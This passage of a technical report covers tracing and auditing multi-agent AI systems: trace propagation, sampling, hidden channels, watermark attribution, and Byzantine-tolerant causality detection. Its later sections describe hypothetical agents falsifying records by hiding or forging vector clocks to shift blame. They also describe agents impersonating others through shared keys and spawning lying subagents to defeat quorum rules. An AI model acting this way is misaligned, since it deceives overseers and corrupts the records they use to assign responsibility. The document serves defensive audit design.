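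Parent links also don't record how one subagent's answer affects another's work. If an agent starts one subagent to find a price and then starts another to check that price, the two subagents' spans have the same parent, just as they would if the subagents had worked in parallel. Under the happens-before relation, the first subagent's work comes before the check, because its answer reached the second subagent through the agent that started both.

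This affects single agents as well. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a set of tools for building agents, describes a span for each turn, from receiving a prompt to producing a response. All model calls and tool calls in the turn are children of that span. The parent links therefore don't show which model call chose a tool or which one received the tool's result. An investigator has to infer both from the times or content of the calls.

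### Sampling

Tracing systems often keep only a sample of their records, because recording everything can be slow and expensive. When Google's tracing system, Dapper, recorded every request to a web search cluster, Sigelman and colleagues measured a 16.3% increase in average response time. When it recorded one request in 16, the increase was 2.1%, which was within the margin of error. Dapper's first production version recorded about one request in 1,024, and Google's clusters still produced more than a terabyte of trace data per day.

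The sampling method determines whether whole chains survive. Suppose A, B and D each independently keep a random 10% of their spans. The chance that all three keep their spans for a given purchase is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. At least one span survives for 27% of purchases, but nearly all of these records are incomplete. If A instead decides once per purchase whether to keep the spans, and B and D follow its decision, 10% of the chains survive complete and the rest leave no spans.

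A sender that records its span sets the sampled bit to 1 in the last field of the traceparent header. W3C recommends that receivers respect this bit, but they may refuse, for example because they are overloaded or don't trust the sender. Another method is to use the trace identifier to decide whether to keep a span. Dapper's collectors hash each trace identifier to a number between 0 and 1 and keep the span if the number is below a set limit. All spans in a trace have the same identifier, so every collector makes the same decision without consulting the others. This works best with random identifiers, and W3C's planned Level 2 of the format adds a flag to mark them.

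Neither method helps when the evidence is in several traces. The purchase has three, each with its own identifier. If the system keeps 10% of traces at random, it keeps all three only 0.1% of the time, no better than when each agent decides for itself. A link from the payment may then refer to a trace that no longer exists.

A system can also wait until a trace is finished and keep it if something went wrong. But D's payment went through without an error, so only a special rule, such as keeping every payment's trace, would keep its trace. The system may also have discarded C's trace before D paid.

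Sigelman and colleagues defend heavy sampling by arguing that any notable pattern that occurs once in a busy service will occur thousands of times. This is a good argument when the goal is to find the cause of slow searches, but an investigator may need the record of one particular payment, and a system that keeps one trace in 1,024 probably wouldn't have it.

Agents have less need of sampling. Dapper takes about 200 nanoseconds to create and close a span, while a model call usually takes seconds. An average Dapper span occupies 426 bytes, so 1,200 agents with 10,000 spans each would produce about 5 gigabytes, which costs little to store. Text takes up much more space. A context of 200,000 tokens is very roughly 800 KB, nearly 2,000 times the size of that span, and the software sends the context to the model again at every step. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry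 Collector* (2026) describes coding agents' traces as expensive to store and hard to understand. It would help investigators if operators kept every span and saved space on repeated text.

### Conventions and platforms in late 2026

A shared header links spans from different tools, but the tools also need shared names for what the spans contain. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define names for calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool. Software that follows these conventions can display an agent's work regardless of which company made the model.

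Each agent framework, the ready-made software on which developers build agents, has to be adapted to these conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how this involves finding suitable places to instrument in the framework's code, matching its operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This takes substantial engineering time for every framework, so OpenTelemetry has tried having a team of agents do much of the work while engineers review their plans and code. Google avoided most of this work because its programs shared the same few libraries.

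Anthropic began exporting traces in this format from its developer platform on October 14, 2026, as a public beta. According to its *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the export covers every agent turn, model call and tool use, with times, token counts and identifiers. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for its agents.

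The contents of a trace from Anthropic's platform depend on where the customer switches tracing on. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) compares the two options. Tracing in Anthropic's own service covers any program that calls it and includes tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search, but not tools that run on the customer's side. Tracing in the customer's code, through Anthropic's programming libraries, includes the customer's tools but not the ones Anthropic runs. If D's file reader and payment tool ran on the company's own computers, tracing only in Anthropic's service would produce no span for either. With both options on, the spans arrive in one trace. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can trace only through the libraries.

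Claude Code, which also runs underneath the Agent SDK, has its own, more detailed tracing. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's spans go under the tool call that started it, so the whole chain of delegation appears in one trace. Each tool call can have separate child spans for waiting for permission and for carrying out the call, and a log event records whether the call was allowed or denied. These details can matter when assigning responsibility because they show whether the agent acted before or after a check. By default, each event carries the identity of the account whose credentials the software uses, so a company that serves many users through one account has to add each user's identity itself.

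### Trace context between agents and tools

The traceparent header was designed for web requests, but agents also communicate in other ways. The Agent SDK puts the header's value in an environment variable, a setting that a program passes to another program it starts. Claude Code reads the value and, if this feature is on, passes it to the shell commands it runs. Any spans a command records then appear under the tool call that ran it.

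Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP messages can travel through a local pipe between two programs, which has no web headers, so OpenTelemetry's convention puts traceparent inside the message, in a metadata field called `_meta`. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different organisations give each other tasks, works over the web, and its documentation recommends the ordinary traceparent header. An A2A message can also list earlier tasks it refers to, which gives an investigator some of the information a span link would.

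Services between the agent and the model must also take part in the trace. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which relays model calls, adds its span to the caller's trace if the caller supplies the trace and parent identifiers in two special headers. Otherwise, the gateway generates a new trace identifier.

### What the agent read, and what it only called

A complete tree can still leave out everything the agents read and wrote. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate attributes for the fact of a call and for its content. For D's part in the purchase, the main ones would look like this:

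| Attribute | What it records | In the purchase | Content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | the agent's name | D | no |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | the model requested | the name of D's model | no |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | the length of the model's input | a number of tokens | no |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | the tool called | the file reader or the payment tool | no |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | what the agent passed to the tool | the file's name, or 9,000 | yes |
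| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | what the tool returned | 10,000 | yes |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | the messages given to the model | B's order and the limit | yes |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | what the model wrote | the decision to pay | yes |

The input messages are the best evidence of what the agent had read when it took a step. A tool's result is slightly weaker evidence, because the software may shorten it before adding it to the context.

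Most systems leave content out of their traces unless the operator asks for it. Digital Matters reports that tracing in Anthropic's service defaults to "Metadata only", with "Full content" as an option. The Agent SDK and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, also omit what the agent reads and writes by default. Docker's documentation for its agent software explains that content is left out because chat histories routinely contain personal data, secrets and internal documents. Dapper left out the content of requests for similar reasons.

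Some systems record the content of prompts and tool calls in their traces. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes an export for Claude in Microsoft's office programs that includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. In a software project described by CNOE (2026), the tracing tools attached full prompts and tool results to spans by default, so every trace contained the full text of every skill (a set of written instructions) available to the agents. The project planned to remove this text and limit the size of each attribute, to stop the leak and to keep the receiving server from rejecting traces that were too large.

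With content off, a trace of the purchase would show that D called the file reader and later the payment tool, and when each call started and how long it took, but not which limit D read. The company could make the trace show this without exporting any text by having its tools add the file's name and version number to each read and write. Google did something similar with Dapper when it labelled every request to its Bigtable database with the name of the table and used the labels to work out which services depended on the same data. If C's write and D's read both had the label "payment limit, version 2", an investigator could connect c2 to d2 even without a span link.

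## Hidden channels and lost trace context

The company can put version labels on the payment limit only if it knows that agents influence one another through that file. Records can have gaps like this even when nobody has tampered with them. Sometimes the tracing software covers a channel, but the trace context (the identifiers or clock values that should travel along the channel) gets lost. In other cases, agents influence each other through a hidden channel, which the software does not record at all. Lost context usually leaves a visible break in the trace, while a trace with a hidden channel can look complete.

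### Where known channels lose context

A trace identifier reaches the end of a chain only if every program along the way copies it from the request it receives to the requests it sends. Suppose D pays through an old payment program that ignores the traceparent header. The program calls the bank without the trace identifier, so the bank starts a new trace. The company has one trace that ends with D and another that starts with a transfer of 9,000.

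Queues cause a similar break. If B leaves its order in a queue and D collects it later, each makes a separate request to the queue. The header on B's request stops at the queue, and the header on D's request comes from D. B's software has to store its identifiers in the message so that D's software can add a span link to B's span. *Spanergy* (2026), a tracing method that takes account of energy use, includes work from a separate trace only if such links connect that trace to the user's original request. It ignores batches, in which one operation handles several messages.

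Retries can also cause tracing problems. If D is slow to answer, B's software may send the order again. If both copies carry the same span identifier, the trace cannot show which one D acted on. If a scheduler restarts the job from a saved copy of the order that lacks the header, the second attempt starts a new trace. B's software can avoid both problems by giving each attempt its own span and linking later attempts to the first.

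Small losses add up over a long chain. If each hop from one program to the next passes the trace context on 98% of the time, and hops fail independently, the context survives a chain of 20 hops with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It survives a chain of 100 hops only about 13% of the time. For the context to survive 99% of 20-hop chains, each hop would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

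But real failures are seldom independent. If the whole 2% comes from one queue that never passes context on, every chain through that queue breaks, while the rest stay intact. This is worse for an investigator whose case involves that queue, but engineers have only one program to fix.

Vector clocks recover from losses better than parent identifiers do, because every message carries the sender's whole list, while later messages don't replace a missing parent identifier. If B's order reached D without its list, d4 would get (0,0,1,4), and all the events of A and B would disappear from the payment's recorded past. But the next message from B that arrived with its list would restore those events to the recorded past of everything D did from then on.

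Investigators can look for payment spans with no parent. D pays only when it has an order, so such a span means a link is missing. They can then search B's spans for an order of the same amount shortly before the payment.

### Channels that nobody counted as channels

A hidden channel gives no such warning, because each agent's own trace can be complete. Almost anything that one agent can change and another can notice may serve as one:

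| Channel | How one agent can influence another | What an ordinary trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file | C raises the limit and D reads it | a write and a read in separate traces |
| Memory store | an agent saves a wrong address, and another looks it up a month later | a search of the store, without the author of the entry |
| Cache | B gets a stored copy of a price that A's tool fetched earlier | an unusually fast tool call by B |
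| Web page | one agent edits a page and another finds it in a search | a web search |
| Shared quota | A uses up the day's price look-ups, so B's look-up fails | an error in B's tool call |

OpenAI's agents made their message board in July 2026 out of a package cache, a store of downloaded software.

Distributed computing researchers disagreed about hidden channels in the 1990s. Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, criticised systems in which the network software itself keeps messages in order. Such software delivers a message to a group of programs only after delivering the group's messages that happen before it. Some versions also deliver all messages to every program in the group in the same order.

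In one example, two copies of a factory's control program share a database. One copy receives a request to start processing a batch of goods, and shortly afterwards the other receives a request to stop. Each copy updates the database and then announces the change to the other programs. The two copies exchanged no messages, so the network software treats the announcements as concurrent and may deliver "stop" before "start". A program that receives them in this order will wrongly conclude that processing is under way.

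In another example, the hidden channel is a fire. A furnace controller reports a fire, a monitor reports that the fire is out, and the controller then reports a second fire. A third program may receive "fire out" last and conclude that nothing is burning.

Cheriton and Skeen argue that designers can rarely be sure that no hidden channel exists. They propose numbering the versions of the data. If each announcement includes the version number of the batch's record, recipients can put the announcements in the right order themselves, without relying on the network. In a footnote, they concede that outside channels can disrupt this method too, for instance if somebody passes on a change before the database has made it final. In their experience this almost never happened, because computer channels were so much faster than outside ones, but they made an exception for very long operations in design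 systems. Many agents' tasks resemble those operations, since an agent may work on an unfinished change for hours while others read about it elsewhere.

Kenneth Birman had developed Isis, a system that ordered messages in this way. In *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen’s Criticism of Causal and Totally Ordered Communication*, he called Cheriton and Skeen's discussion "distorted and incomplete". According to MIT CSAIL's *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013), an account from a reading group, Birman held that ordering should come with other guarantees, and that the network should provide it so that programmers need not work out which orderings their applications require.

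Birman (1995), in *Building Secure and Reliable Network Applications*, also disputed the claimed overhead. By his account, Cheriton and Skeen claimed that it grows with the square of the number of processes, whereas a vector clock needs only one entry for each active sender in a group, and a group rarely has more than two or three active senders. But he saw some merit in their argument that no single guarantee suits every application. His later system, Horus, made ordering optional, and he did not expect future systems to enforce causal order everywhere. MIT CSAIL's reading group judged that, at least for data stores, the side that preferred leaving ordering to the application seemed to have won.

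The arguments about overhead and convenience matter mainly to network designers. For an investigator, the objection about hidden channels holds whether or not those arguments do, because a record made only from messages cannot show what passed outside them.

### A clock stored with the data

Lamport suggested two remedies for the telephone call made outside his system. The caller could read out the timestamp of the first request, and the friend could ask the system to give the second request a later one. Alternatively, the computers could use physical clocks synchronised closely enough that the second request always gets a later timestamp.

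In the purchase, only the first remedy would connect C's change to the payment, with the file acting as the caller. If the file stores C's list of counters with the limit, the payment's list becomes (2,2,2,4), which puts c2 in the payment's causal past.

The file should keep a separate list for each value it holds. If it also contained suppliers' telephone numbers and A had corrected one of them, a single list for the whole file would add A's correction to the payment's causal past when D read the limit. Reads also should not change the stored list. If we treat the file as a process, every read happens before all later operations on the file, so D's read would appear able to influence the next agent that looks up the limit, even though D changed nothing.

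A company cannot add clocks to somebody else's web page, but it can record the full input to each model call. That record includes whatever came through hidden channels, because anything an agent reads has to enter its context. If D's context contains the figure 10,000 and none of the messages it received does, D got the figure some other way. The investigator then knows that the channel led to D and still has to find out where it began. This method works only if the operator records content, which most systems leave out by default. It also fails if an agent changes another agent's tool without any visible result. For example, if somebody altered the account number inside D's payment tool, D's context might look the same.

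### What the start and end of an operation reveal

Without version numbers, an investigator can't always tell from recorded times whether C's write came before D's read. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) proves that this limit applies to every method based on the start and end of operations.

Operations on shared memory can be ordered in two ways. In real-time order, one operation precedes another if it ends before the other starts. In the order of information flow, which is Lamport's happens-before relation applied to shared memory, one operation precedes another if a chain of reads and writes carries information from the first to the second. Neither order contains the other. C could finish raising the limit before A looks up a price, with no information passing between them. And if C's write and D's read overlap, D may get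 the new limit even though the write had not ended when the read started.

The proof concerns real-time order. An outside monitor records each operation's start and end in a separate step, slightly before or after the real event. Its log therefore places the end of C's write only within a short interval, and the start of D's read within another. If these intervals overlap, the log is the same whether the write ended just before the read started or just after, so any answer based on the log will be wrong in one of the two cases. Better clocks would not help, because the proof already assumes that the exact order of the monitor's records is known.

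The errors a monitor makes depend on where it makes its records. If it records the start before the operation really starts and the end after it really ends, every precedence it reports is genuine, but it misses some. If it makes both records during the operation, it finds every genuine precedence but also reports false ones. A monitor that always records just before the real start and end, or always just after, can make both kinds of error. Here are two examples, with times in milliseconds:

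| | Records made outside the operation | Records made inside the operation |
|---|---|---|
| C's write really ends | 10 | 10 |
| D's read really starts | 12 | 8 |
| Recorded end of the write | 14 | 6 |
| Recorded start of the read | 11 | 9 |
| Did the write end before the read started? | yes | no |
| Answer according to the records | no | yes |

Rodríguez and colleagues note that Dapper and a similar system, X-Trace, also record only the entry and exit of calls. They think this is why some tracers report false dependencies and others miss real ones. A span is an outside record if the caller's software opens it before a call and closes it afterwards, and an inside record if the store makes it while handling the call.

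An investigator deciding whether to clear C should prefer outside records. C's write cannot have affected D's read if the read ended before the write started. Outside records show that order only when it is true, so an investigator who relies on them will never clear C wrongly, but will sometimes fail to clear C even though the read ended first. Inside records could show that order even when the read and write overlapped, in which case D might have read the new limit.

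To establish that C's change reached D, the investigator needs to know the order in which information flowed, which times cannot show. Vector clocks recover that order exactly if they cover every read and write inside the operations. For the purchase, this again means recording which version of the limit D read.

Recording starts and ends takes little time. Rodríguez and colleagues tested three monitors on a 64-core computer, running 64 threads (lines of execution that run in parallel) that each performed 10,000 operations. The slowest monitor took about 0.7 seconds on average, less time than a typical model call takes.

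### Missing links from the operating system

When a tool has no tracing of its own, the operating system can supply some of the missing links, because the tool's messages pass through it. Linux's eBPF facility runs small programs inside the operating system whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a message being sent. *Nahida* (2023) uses eBPF to trace applications without changing their code. It records which thread receives a request, follows any new threads this thread creates, and passes the trace context to the requests they send.

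In tests on applications made of many small services, *Nahida* tracked at least 93.6% of requests correctly, even when a request produced 97 spans. If "correctly" means that every span in a request was linked correctly, each link succeeded about 99.93% of the time. At 98% per link, only about 14% of 97-span requests would have been tracked correctly. Some errors occurred because the eBPF program did not run when a service sent its response, so that service's span was missing. Jaeger, which requires changes to the application's code, tracked every request correctly. DeepFlow, another eBPF tool, could not connect parent spans to their children because the identifier it relied on was always zero.

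*CrossTrace* (2025) also uses eBPF, but adds the trace identifiers afterwards. Programs on each machine work out which spans belong together, and a central service then gives each group a shared trace identifier so ordinary trace viewers can display it.

Both systems follow requests between services, so neither would connect C's write to D's read. An operating system can log file operations, but only on machines the company controls. It also cannot easily distinguish between agents if one program switches between several of them within a thread.

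### Links inferred from timing

Investigators can also infer links between steps from the times in existing logs. In 2014, Chow and colleagues described The Mystery Machine, a system that does this for Facebook. The logs have to identify the request each step belongs to, but they don't have to record which step led to which. The software starts by assuming every possible rule of certain kinds, such as "step X always ends before step Y starts", and drops a rule as soon as it finds a request that breaks it. Chow and colleagues applied this method to over 1.3 million requests.

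The surviving rules describe how the system normally works. From thousands of purchases, the method could learn that D always checks the limit before it pays, but not who changed the limit before a particular payment. The method also needs many requests that follow similar steps, and agents often choose different steps each time.

TraceWeaver (2024) reconstructs individual requests from the times at which each service received and sent messages and from a map of which services call which, made in a test environment. If a service receives a request at 12:00:00 and answers it at 12:00:05, any calls it made for that request and waited for must fall between those times. If several matches are possible, TraceWeaver chooses the one with the most typical delays. Its accuracy was about 90%.

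This kind of matching is harder with agents, because a model call takes longer the more the model writes, which makes typical delays a poor guide. Suppose D receives two orders, at 12:00:00 and 12:00:02, and makes two payments, at 12:00:06 and 12:00:07. Either order could have led to either payment. An investigator should compare contents before relying on times, since different amounts would show which order led to which payment. An error rate of 10% is tolerable when engineers are looking for a slow service, but it is high for a finding about a single payment.

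### Authorship recovered from the text

Sometimes only the text survives, for instance after somebody has pasted several agents' work into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting evidence of authorship into the text itself. Before writing each token, a language model scores every possible token. In the proposed method, each agent has its own key, and its software uses the key and the preceding token to raise some scores slightly and lower others. Over many tokens, the agent's text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would explain.

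An auditor who has all the keys scores each stretch of 64 tokens against every key. The auditor's software looks for places where the signal shifts from one agent to another, then assigns each segment between shifts to the best-scoring agent. Using the keys did not significantly change the agents' performance on arithmetic and school mathematics, though each test had only 100 problems.

On texts by four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that divided up the same texts without a signal got at most 32% right. Nian and colleagues also adapted two existing watermarks (hidden statistical signals in text) by giving each agent its own key, and these reached 74% to 84%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a separate signal for each agent rather than from the details of this method.

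Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from records of failed runs and had a language model identify the agent at fault. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the signal, depending on the procedure, and in at most 4.2% without it. With the names left in, it was right in 33% to 54% of cases, so the signal restored only part of the accuracy lost by removing them.

The signal survives some editing. In tests where the auditor knew the true boundaries between segments, cutting a quarter of the text lowered token accuracy by 0.6%. Translating the text into French and back lowered it by 2.4%, and doing the same through Chinese lowered it by 5.3%. Replacing a tenth of the segments with text that had no signal lowered it by 5.6%.

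This could help identify the sender on a hidden channel, because a passage should keep its signal when somebody copies it word for word. If D had read a long instruction in a shared file, an auditor could test the copy in D's context against every agent's key, even if the file named no author. But in the purchase, C wrote only a number, which is far too short to carry a detectable signal.

The signal also identifies only who wrote a passage, not what the writer had read. If B restated A's wrong price in its own words, the passage would carry B's signal. The method can show the order in which the agents' text appears in the final document, but this may differ from the order in which they wrote or sent messages. Nian and colleagues also assume that every agent's software applies its key honestly, and they do not address forged or deliberately suppressed signals.

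## Records falsified by agents or intermediaries

Records lost by accident usually leave a visible gap in a trace. But an agent that falsifies its records, or a program that alters messages between agents, can leave records that are consistent with each other, so an investigator may see no reason to look further.

In the purchase, A sends B a wrong price, B orders D to pay 9,000, and the payment gets the vector clock (2,2,1,4). Suppose B hides A's message and sends its order with the vector clock (0,1,0,0), as if the order were B's first event. The payment then gets (0,1,1,4). A no longer appears in the payment's recorded past, so B looks like the origin of the figure.

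B can also shift blame onto A. Suppose A never sent a price and the error was B's own. If B attaches (2,2,0,0) to its order, as if a message from A had arrived, the payment gets (2,2,1,4), just as in the honest run, and A takes the blame for B's error.

A relay between B and D could make either change without B's knowledge. B's log and D's log would then contain different lists for the same order. An investigator could tell from the mismatch that someone had falsified a list, but not whether it was B, D or the relay.

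### Why one dishonest agent is enough

Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025), in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, examined how much an honest process can find out about its own causal past when others may lie. They call a process Byzantine if it may deviate from its protocol in any way, for instance by misreporting what it sent or received. Their model makes these assumptions:

- There are n processes, and each can send messages to every other. Messages from one process to another arrive in the order of sending.
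- The system is asynchronous, with no limit on message delays or on how much faster one process may run than another.
- Up to t of the processes are Byzantine.
- A Byzantine process cannot impersonate another process or create new ones.

An algorithm collects a history of the run, and this history may differ from what really happened. The algorithm succeeds for an event f of an honest process if the collected history has a path to f from exactly those events that really happened before f. A false negative is a real path that the history omits, as when B hides A's message, and a false positive is a path in the history that never existed, as when B invents a message.

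Misra and Kshemkalyani prove that no algorithm can always succeed if even one process is Byzantine. Two runs of the purchase show why:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A sends B the price of 9,000 | yes | yes |
| When the message reaches B | before B's order | after B's order |
| Where B got the figure in its order | from A's message | from the same wrong price list that A read |
| What B's log shows | order first, then receipt | order first, then receipt |
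| Is B's log true? | no | yes |
| Does a2 happen before d4? | yes | no |

Both runs produce the same logs, so any method that uses only the logs must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one run. The example requires an asynchronous system. If every message had to arrive within a second, B could not claim that A's message took a minute.

False positives can arise when two agents' logs conflict. Suppose B's log contains a message from A, but A's log does not. Either A sent the message and deleted its record of it, or B invented the message. Each explanation requires only one dishonest agent, and the logs provide no evidence for one over the other.

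The theorem only rules out a method that is right every time, so an investigator can still reach a probable answer. For example, if A and B had no common source for the price, they are unlikely to have arrived at 9,000 independently.

Events that involve only one process are even harder to verify, because no other process records them. A Byzantine process can hide such an event or make one up. AI agents may have fewer of these events than ordinary programs, since another company often runs the model or tool and can keep its own record of each call.

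In their formal proof, Misra and Kshemkalyani instead argue that exact detection would also solve consensus, the problem of getting all honest processes to agree on one value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. Misra and Kshemkalyani's proof relies on the claim that exact detection would require identifying all the liars, but they support this claim only informally. The argument from pairs of look-alike runs does not depend on it.

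If processes can crash but never falsify records, exact detection of causality is possible, because each message can carry its sender's history. But if some processes do falsify records, even a reliable list of which ones do so is not enough. An investigator who learns that B falsifies records still doesn't know whether A's message reached B before the order.

An investigator might also want a snapshot of the system, which is a set of saved states, one per process. A snapshot is consistent if no state includes the receipt of a message that the sender's state does not show as sent. Kshemkalyani and Misra (2025), in *Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems*, prove that one Byzantine process also makes it impossible to guarantee a consistent snapshot of an asynchronous system. Anyone who restarts a group of agents from saved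 states therefore relies on the agents, or the software around them, to have saved those states accurately.

### What signatures prevent

A program computes a digital signature from a message and a secret key. Others can check the signature but cannot produce it without the key. If agents sign every message, B can no longer invent a message from A. But B can still hide a message it received, and every signature in the two runs above could be genuine.

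Misra and Kshemkalyani's results have the same pattern, with some conditions:

| How processes send messages | False positives without cryptography | False positives with cryptography | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| to one process | possible | preventable if t < n/3, ignoring content | always possible |
| to a group | possible | preventable if t < n/3, ignoring content | always possible |
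| to everybody | preventable if t < n/3 | preventable if t < n/3 | always possible |

Messages sent to every process need no cryptography because each process can check them itself. The processes repeat every message to one another before accepting it, so all honest processes accept the same messages if fewer than a third lie. If B's order cites a message from A that D has not received, D leaves that message out of the history. This prevents invented links, but it also omits a real link if A's message is genuine but slow to arrive.

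For private messages, the sender encrypts the text and sends the encrypted version to all processes. They can then check that A sent B something, though only B can read it. B could still cite a meaningless message from A as its source for the price, and the others would see only that a message existed. The words "ignoring content" in the table refer to this gap. An investigator who later obtains the key can check the citation by reading the message.

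The condition t < n/3 allows one liar among the four agents in the purchase and 399 among 1,200.

### Counting only paths through honest agents

Because exact detection is impossible, Misra and Kshemkalyani also define a weaker relation, "Byzantine happened before". It applies Lamport's three rules to correct processes only, so one event precedes another if a path through only correct processes connects them. If B is dishonest, C's idle note still precedes the payment in this relation, but A's message does not, even though it led to the payment.

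Algorithms can detect this relation without errors, however many processes lie, if each message goes either to one process or to all of them. After each message, a process reports to all the others what it has done since its last report. No other process can alter these reports, so a path through correct processes always appears in them. Messages to groups require cryptography if the system must also guarantee that all correct members of a group receive the same messages.

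But D does not know which processes are honest, so it cannot tell which of the paths it finds run only through honest ones. Misra and Kshemkalyani call their result "of questionable practical use". It is more useful to an investigator who has separate evidence about honesty. If an inspection shows that the recording software of A, B and D was intact, the investigator can rely on the paths that run only through those three agents.

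*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) explains why only paths through honest agents can justify a belief. The proof starts with a real run and constructs a second one. In the second run, agents with an honest path to D act as they did in the first, the liars send the same messages, and agents whose only paths to D lead through liars do nothing. D cannot tell the two runs apart. If B is the liar, A sends no price in the second run, so B's order gives D no sound reason to believe that A ever sent one.

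D does not know who is lying, so it has to allow for every possible set of liars. If at most f agents lie, D needs direct confirmation from f+1 agents, because at least one of them must be honest. To guard against one liar, D could require the price from both A and another agent that looked it up separately. Two copies of A's price that pass through B would count as one confirmation.

Barbaraci and Cachin (2026), in *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering*, object that the weaker relation omits influence that passes through dishonest processes, which may be what matters most. In their example, one of four processes sends a message to the other three. One of the three is dishonest. It reads the message early and sends everyone a message that depends on the original, without declaring the dependency. If the network delays the original, the other two processes receive the dishonest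 message first and have no sign that it depends on anything. In a registry of names, the dishonest process could use this to claim a name that someone else was about to register.

Barbaraci and Cachin's protocol orders messages without relying on senders to report what they have read. It hides the content of each honest sender's message until enough honest processes have scheduled it for delivery. If one of four processes is dishonest, two honest ones are enough. A message counts as earlier than another sender's message if enough honest processes had scheduled it before any honest process first saw the other one. A dishonest process cannot respond to content that is still hidden, so it cannot get a response ordered before the original message.

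This definition can also impose an order on unrelated messages. As with the approximate clocks, that error is safer for an investigator than missing a link. But the protocol has five rounds, and in four of them every process sends a message to every other. With 1,200 agents, one broadcast would require about 5.8 million protocol messages. The protocol also covers only what agents broadcast through it. If B learned the price from a shared file, the recorded order might not reflect that.

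### Exact detection when messages have a deadline

Exact detection becomes possible in synchronous systems, which have known limits on message delays and on differences in speed. *Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2024) gives two methods.

One method replaces each process with 3t+1 copies, of which at most t may send false messages. The correct copies start in the same state and handle the same messages in the same order, so they produce the same output. A receiver accepts a message only if t+1 copies of the sender have sent identical versions of it, so at least one correct copy must have sent it. The history sent with the message gets the same protection, so faulty copies cannot add or remove events.

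To tolerate one liar among the copies of each agent, the purchase would need 16 processes instead of four. Each message between agents would become 16 messages, and the receiving copies would have to exchange further messages to agree on the order. Tolerating two liars per agent would take seven copies of each agent and 49 messages for each original one. This method also works when the network meets the time limits only during some periods, which is a more realistic assumption for agents that communicate over the internet.

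It makes more sense to copy the software that records and forwards messages than to copy the AI models. The software can be deterministic and costs far less to run than a model. Copying the models would probably not work well, because their output is partly random and honest copies might never send t+1 identical messages. One misleading web page might also deceive all copies of a model at once, while the proof allows only t of them to fail.

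The other method, which needs no copies, has processes broadcast their messages in encrypted form and jointly decrypt them at the end of a fixed series of rounds. Every process can therefore determine when B became able to read A's price, so B cannot pretend that the message arrived later. With four agents and one liar, each message takes three rounds and 20 protocol messages. The method works as long as at least two processes are honest, but it covers only sends and receipts and fails if dishonest processes communicate outside the system. Copies protect against such private communication because a few dishonest copies cannot produce the t+1 matching messages that a receiver requires.

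### Borrowed identities and new agents

All of Misra and Kshemkalyani's results assume that a Byzantine process cannot impersonate another process or create new ones. AI agents may be able to do both. The impossibility results would still hold, since these abilities only make lying harder to detect, but the methods that work under this assumption can become unreliable.

One agent can impersonate another if they use the same account or key, or if it can read the other's key. A signature proves only that somebody used agent A's key. If that key is in a file that agent B can open, B can sign an invented price as A. Operators can prevent this by giving each agent its own key and keeping all keys in software that the agents cannot reach.

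Creating new agents defeats any rule that counts participants. With four agents, the condition t < n/3 allows one liar. If B starts one subagent that lies on its behalf, two of the five agents are liars, which is more than a third. The subagent could also supply the second confirmation that D was waiting for. One remedy is to count an agent and all its subagents as one participant. But if a coordinating agent started all the others, the whole group then counts as one, and D cannot get independent confirmation from any of them.

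In the theorems, a "correct" process follows its protocol exactly. Nobody can specify exactly what an AI model should write, but tracing only requires an agent's records to be true. In the purchase example, agent A misreads the price, but its records are true, so the mistake does not harm the reconstruction.

Recording software usually writes the spans without the model's involvement. B's model can write "A told me the price is 9,000" in its order, whether or not this is true, but it can change the span only if its tools give it access to the recording software or its files. An investigator should therefore treat a message's text as the agent's own statement and the span as separate evidence, whose reliability depends on how well the recorder is protected from the agent.

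### Recording at a gateway

The most direct defence is to send all messages and tool calls through a gateway, a program on another machine that keeps a log the agents cannot write to. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a system for controlling what agents may do. The agent's own software holds neither the keys nor the rules. The system adds a row to a log outside the agent's machine for every authentication attempt and every decision to allow or refuse a tool call.

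If the messages in the purchase passed through a gateway that logged them, the log would show that the gateway delivered A's price to B before B sent the order. B could not hide a message it had received or invent one it had not. The log would not show whether the price entered the context of B's model, and it would miss any messages that bypassed the gateway.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites another preprint's test of logs kept inside and outside an agent's software. The testers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A protected log that the software kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. This is strong evidence for keeping the log outside the agent's software, although 28 cases are too few to show that such a log never misses anything.

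A gateway is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it adds a participant that everybody assumes to be honest. Misra and Kshemkalyani make this point about trusted hardware and similar components, which in effect give the system a reliable central authority. An investigator must then ask who could have altered the gateway. If the company under investigation runs it, the company's staff may be able to change the log even if the agents cannot.

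### Hash-chained logs

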